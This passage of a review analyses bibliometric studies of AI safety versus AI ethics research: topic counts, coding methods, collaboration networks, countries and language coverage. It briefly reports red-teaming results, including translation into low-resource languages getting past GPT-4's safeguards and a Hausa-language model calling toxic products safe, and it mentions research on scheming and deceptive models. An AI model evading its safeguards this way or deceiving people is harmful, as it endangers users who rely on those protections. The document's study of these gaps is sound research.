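Silva and Oduro use one of these counts to argue that AI safety should cover racism. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. A language model sorted each paper into safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second pass dropped papers that treated safety or ethics as a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

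Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total and numbered 1,213 in 2025. Sorting the papers slightly differently could reverse safety's lead of 69, but the lead was much wider at the seven conferences on machine learning and language, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
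|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions harm to people or groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Analyzes a model's internals | 38% | 2% |
| Uses data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Studies a deployed system | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only eight of the papers mention race, six of them just as an attribute in a data set, and none names Black communities. Several teams studied the side effects of safety work itself and found that toxicity filters and alignment training harm minority users, especially speakers of African American English. They published these findings as ethics research, so a researcher who reads only safety papers could easily miss them.

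### Testing the counts

Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took this definition partly from AI companies' frameworks, which list the dangers that would make the companies add safeguards. Most of these frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover it.

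Which papers count as safety research depends on the definition. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, drew on many of the same conferences as Silva and Oduro but counted robustness as safety. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety and found only 27% in their own safety class. The two teams agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. Measured growth also depends on the definition. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of safety papers in the narrow sense more than tripled, while Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports a 29% rise in papers on the broader subject of responsible AI.

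The definition also risks circularity. Under the sorting rules, a paper on social bias in language models goes to ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem, so the rules partly explain why the safety papers contain little about race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three measures that they say don't depend on how they sorted the papers.

They first count how often safety papers mention race at all. This count depends on the sorting rules, which had already moved most papers on racial bias to other categories. It is still meaningful that so few of the remaining papers mention race even in passing.

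A vocabulary check of the 254 papers that focus on race found only three that describe racial harm in safety terms. But the model that coded the vocabulary had access to each paper's class, which may have influenced its coding. And a paper about discrimination will use the language of ethics almost by definition.

The best of the three checks is where the research appears. The three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of the 254 that focus on race. The four machine-learning conferences published 76% of all the papers but only 30 of those 254. This result depends much less on how the team sorted the papers, although the team didn't look for race in papers it had classed as reliability or general machine learning. Research on racial harm rarely appears where most safety research does, but these figures don't show whether researchers choose not to submit it there or reviewers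 reject it.

A different language model repeated the coding on a sample. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its labels matched the original model's closely on whether a paper named Black communities (0.91), fairly well on whether it mentioned harm to people (0.70), and only moderately on whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to count (0.46). One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 disagreements and agreed with the original label in 96.

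The 11% figure for harm to people needs more caution than these scores suggest, because the model's coding instructions excluded catastrophic risk by itself. An abstract that warned deceptive AI could kill everyone would therefore be coded as mentioning no harm to people. The gap between 11% and 78% is real, but it partly reflects how specifically authors describe who gets hurt.

### Where is the catastrophe?

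Catastrophic risk is rare in the safety papers too. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers (1.3%) whose main topic was control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. These are the subjects the catastrophic-risk courses and fellowships emphasize.

A second count gives a higher figure. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post researched with a grant from BlueDot, covers three machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 and finds 2,328 safety papers, of which 101 (4.3%) are on the same four subjects. The 2,328 papers include 999 from 2026, when safety reached 8.3% of accepted papers with one conference still to come. The two counts aren't fully independent, because they use nearly identical classes and language models from the same family. Even so, both put more than 95% of conference safety papers outside these four subjects.

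Papers that neither count links to catastrophe may still be relevant to it. Each paper is counted under one main topic, so a method for training a model not to deceive people may count as alignment training. An interpretability researcher may hope to catch a scheming model but leave this out of the abstract because reviewers think the idea is far-fetched. Both counts also leave out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where a lot of work on control and dangerous capabilities appears. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) did include papers from the websites of 35 safety organizations and some individual researchers, and found that AI systems' instrumental goals were among the most frequent risks in one of its main categories. Conference papers therefore probably understate the field's interest in catastrophe.

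### How often safety and ethics researchers collaborate

Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and mapped which researchers had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. If researchers in two groups of similar size paired up at random, about half of collaborations would stay within a group. Their tests rule out chance as an explanation for the difference.

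The paper describes 83.1% as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That isn't quite right, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, and the published percentages add up with no links left over for this mixed group. If safety authors have 1,000 links with one another, and these are 73.5% of their links, then about 361 more go to ethics authors. Those 361 are 31.8% of ethics authors' links, since the other 68.2% stay within ethics, so ethics authors have about 773 links with one another. That puts 1,773 of 2,134 links within a field, which matches the published 83.1%.

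Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to the nearer field. The division between the fields is real, but more people may work in both than the headline figure implies. The 51% figure probably overstates how many do, though, because a single stray keyword was enough to classify an author as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people connect AI safety and AI ethics research is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers, but this figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from having a few prolific authors, as any research network does. The share of safety–ethics pairs who can reach each other in five steps is better evidence of separation, at 16.9% compared with 21.5%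 under random labels. Co-authorship also misses links between people who read and cite one another but haven't written a paper together.

### Problems the two fields share

People who never collaborate may still be working on the same thing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, and one of them labeled each paper with up to three risks and remedies. They found seven groups of risks that both fields study:

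- systems whose decisions nobody can explain
- poorly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- data of unknown origin
- conditions that differ from those in training
- malicious use

The health ministry's chatbot could have most of these problems. If nobody can tell why it recommended a dose, an ethics researcher will want an explanation that the patient can use to complain, while a safety researcher will want one that helps engineers prevent the next mistake. The same logs might serve both researchers, but they might never discuss what to record.

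Other problems appear almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics papers cover the use of algorithms to manage workers, environmental inequity, and people's ability to challenge a decision. Safety papers cover AI agents that collude, systems that improve themselves, and models whose stated reasoning differs from their real reasoning. Ethics researchers also often work with the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do.

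The wording of safety papers has grown more like that of ethics papers over time, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. The two fields can also disagree about a topic even when they use the same label for it. Both study models that anyone can download, for example, but ethics papers focus on who is accountable for them, while safety papers focus on how people might misuse them. The comparison identifies topics on which the two fields could work together, but it doesn't show whether researchers in either field want to.

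### Which countries the research comes from

The most recent figures by country come from *AI safety*, a page of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Research Almanac*, maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Top-cited articles are the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share | Growth | Share of top-cited articles |
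|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 4% |

France, Italy and Japan complete the top ten, which includes no country in Africa or Latin America. India is the newcomer, with almost sixteen times as many articles in 2024 as in 2019, though other researchers cite them much less often.

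These figures use a very broad definition of safety and imply a total of about 56,000 articles, more than 25 times as many as Silva and Oduro found at their ten conferences. ETO's earlier release, *Still a drop in the bucket*, warns that the totals are estimates, leave out articles published only in Chinese, and include some articles with no information about where the authors work. It gave the United States 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500. The newer American count is lower, even though it covers a later period in which American output was growing. A change in ETO's data or method is a more likely reason than an American decline.

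The United States seems to specialize in safety. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) finds that China produced 36% of all AI publications in 2025 and the United States 12%. American organizations nonetheless published nearly twice as much safety research as Chinese ones, although Chinese-language articles missing from the count explain some of the difference.

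Research on AI bias is no more evenly spread across countries. *Whose fairness?* (2026) finds that 48.7% of papers on AI bias had first authors in the United States. India had 20 such papers, the most of any underrepresented region, compared with 337 for the United States. More ethics research of the current kind would therefore cover more harms but might not involve many more countries.

### Which languages the research covers

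Language coverage is the best-documented gap. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety data sets were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and concludes that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions.

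One of the reviewed studies comes close to the hypothetical chatbot. An open model from OpenAI, answering in Hausa, a major West African language, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Another team showed in 2023 that translating a harmful request into a language with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. Newer models may do better, but the result should worry people with any of the four conceptions of AI safety, because an attacker who wants help with a pathogen can also use a translation program.

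Lemofouet and colleagues describe experiments in which training a model on a new language weakened its safeguards, even though the training data were harmless. The development framing would encourage a ministry to adapt an open model to the languages its patients speak, and the ministry would need to test the safeguards again afterward.

In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) ranked 58 African languages by their readiness for future safety benchmarks. They judged that the rest of the continent's more than 2,000 languages need basic support first. In results they compiled, GPT-4.1 scored an average of 67 across 14 African languages, compared with 81 in English. The tests measured how well the model handles tasks such as translation and mathematics in each language, not whether it refuses dangerous requests.

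Languages rank higher if they have plenty of text, existing benchmarks, many speakers and a government with an AI policy. This is sensible for a team that has to build a benchmark soon, but speakers of the least-supported languages, who may need the tests most, could get them last. Azime and colleagues also want the ranking to guide investment in those languages, which would help if donors use it that way.

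Researchers haven't settled how much local knowledge such tests need. Lemofouet and colleagues report that a moderation tool built for Singapore, with local categories of harm and mixtures of languages, beat commercial products across 17 benchmarks. They also report that for most languages with little data, translating a text into English and then checking it for toxicity works better than checking the original with a multilingual tool. Translation may be enough to detect an ordinary insult but useless when a text mentions a remedy known only by its local name.

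### Jobs, water and access

The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) describes a discussion of dangers that most safety agendas omit. Automation could end the outsourcing work that African countries had hoped would help them develop, and data centers could take water and energy from communities already short of both.

Such subjects are rare even in ethics research. Of the 4,226 ethics papers that Silva and Oduro found, 58 are mainly about labor, 42 about the Global South and decolonial perspectives, and 33 about environmental and societal impact, or 3% in total. Neither field uses the development framing much, so merging them wouldn't fill the gap. Economists and development researchers may well study these problems, but they rarely publish at machine-learning conferences.

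Patients and workers could also suffer harms that tests of a model did not predict. Fewer than one safety paper in a hundred studies a system in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) likewise finds that AI companies' safety papers concentrate on testing and alignment, with little on risks after deployment.

### A narrow field or a plural one

The critics' own numbers give some support for keeping the field narrow. Silva and Oduro found 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, against 28 on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. Even if the second figure should be several times higher, conference researchers have studied these dangers much less. If one of them could kill millions of people, it seems worth having a community of specialists who work only on such dangers.

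Researchers in a narrow field can also agree more easily on what counts as progress. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument", which holds that ethics researchers often call for justice or inclusion without telling an engineer what to change. Red-teamers, by contrast, can report whether an attack worked. But clear standards favor whatever is easy to measure. A benchmark can score a chatbot's answer about a drug dose, but not whether the patient understood it or had anyone to ask.

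Advocates of a plural safety field often start with the harms that a narrow one misses. The strongest examples are failures of safety measures themselves, such as filters that penalize a dialect or safeguards that stop working in Hausa. People who worry about extinction can also see these as safety problems, because the protection fails for some of the people who rely on it.

A wider range of research approaches would also provide more independent checks. When 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, a flaw in the common benchmarks can distort results across the literature. Ethics researchers more often audit real systems or work with participants, so they would make different mistakes. They might also notice conflicts between goals. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports evidence that improving privacy can make a system less fair and that improving safety can make it less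 accurate. Teams that each test for only one quality could therefore all report success on a system that had become worse overall.

Who decides which harms count also affects the legitimacy of safety research. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They considered the technical agenda inadequate for the critical questions. People who had no say in which harms count have less reason to accept the results, particularly when the companies that cause the harms make the decision. The same problem would arise if a few ethics researchers in the United States made it.

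Publication counts give only weak support to the "distraction argument", made by many critics, that work on catastrophe takes people and money away from work on present harms. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and kept roughly the same share overall, though their share at the machine-learning and language conferences had slipped to 4.2% by 2025. If safety research had not grown so quickly, ethics might have grown faster, or the extra researchers might have worked on making models more capable.

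Separating the choice of what to study from the choice of what to test reduces some of the disagreement. A small team can reasonably work only on scheming models, but a company that releases one model worldwide has to test for other problems too. Roytburg and Miller suggest benchmarks that a model passes only if it both resists attacks and treats groups fairly. Reporting how often safeguards fail in each language and dialect would be another modest step that wouldn't require control researchers to change subject.

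Plurality also has drawbacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that compromise can dilute both agendas, and that confrontation is sometimes more useful. Silva and Oduro worry that safety researchers will absorb work on race on their own terms, perhaps by reducing it to another score. A field could cover more topics this way and still give the people affected no say.

### Why training may not explain the pattern

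Training programs teach people to run experiments on models, which is also the kind of work the field publishes. Kuhn's account of training would explain this match, but there are several other possible explanations.

Companies are one source of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counts 255 safety and reliability papers from companies between January 2020 and March 2025, about a fifth of their generative AI research. It counts 438 from universities, about a seventh of theirs. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds 107 safety papers with authors from Google DeepMind, 74 with authors from OpenAI and 51 with authors from Anthropic. Companies also supply many of the models that other people study.

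Conferences and their reviewers also influence what gets studied. The evidence for this is unusually clear because ethics papers appear at both machine-learning and ethics conferences. At two of the big machine-learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy, which has established mathematical methods, while those at ethics conferences are spread across governance, participation and accountability. Safety research might look quite different if the same people had developed it at ethics conferences.

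The available technology has also changed what safety researchers study. Work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, as chatbots became available for anyone to experiment on. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but these percentages imply about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. Theorists kept publishing at much the same rate, and their share fell because other safety research grew. BlueDot's decision to drop the subject from its course in the same period therefore probably doesn't explain the decline.

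The programs directly produce a small share of safety papers. MATS led 48 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text was available for the LessWrong count, about 2% and more than any other organization. In 2026, 150 of 954 papers had a link to any safety organization or funder on the count's list, down from five of nine in 2019. The counters estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and they wouldn't identify a former fellow who now works in an ordinary university department. Still, most new safety papers seem to come from people outside the network that runs the programs.

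The subjects MATS fellows work on don't match those of the published papers well either. In winter 2024–25, 31% of fellows were in the oversight and control track, while those topics make up 7% of the papers in the LessWrong count. Fellows may publish elsewhere, or the conferences may reflect trends that MATS doesn't set.

Researchers could extend the waiting-list comparison to what people publish. They should include preprints and reports, and search for papers outside AI safety as well as within it. Otherwise, a waitlisted applicant who went on to study biased hiring software or how governments should buy chatbots would appear to have stopped doing research.
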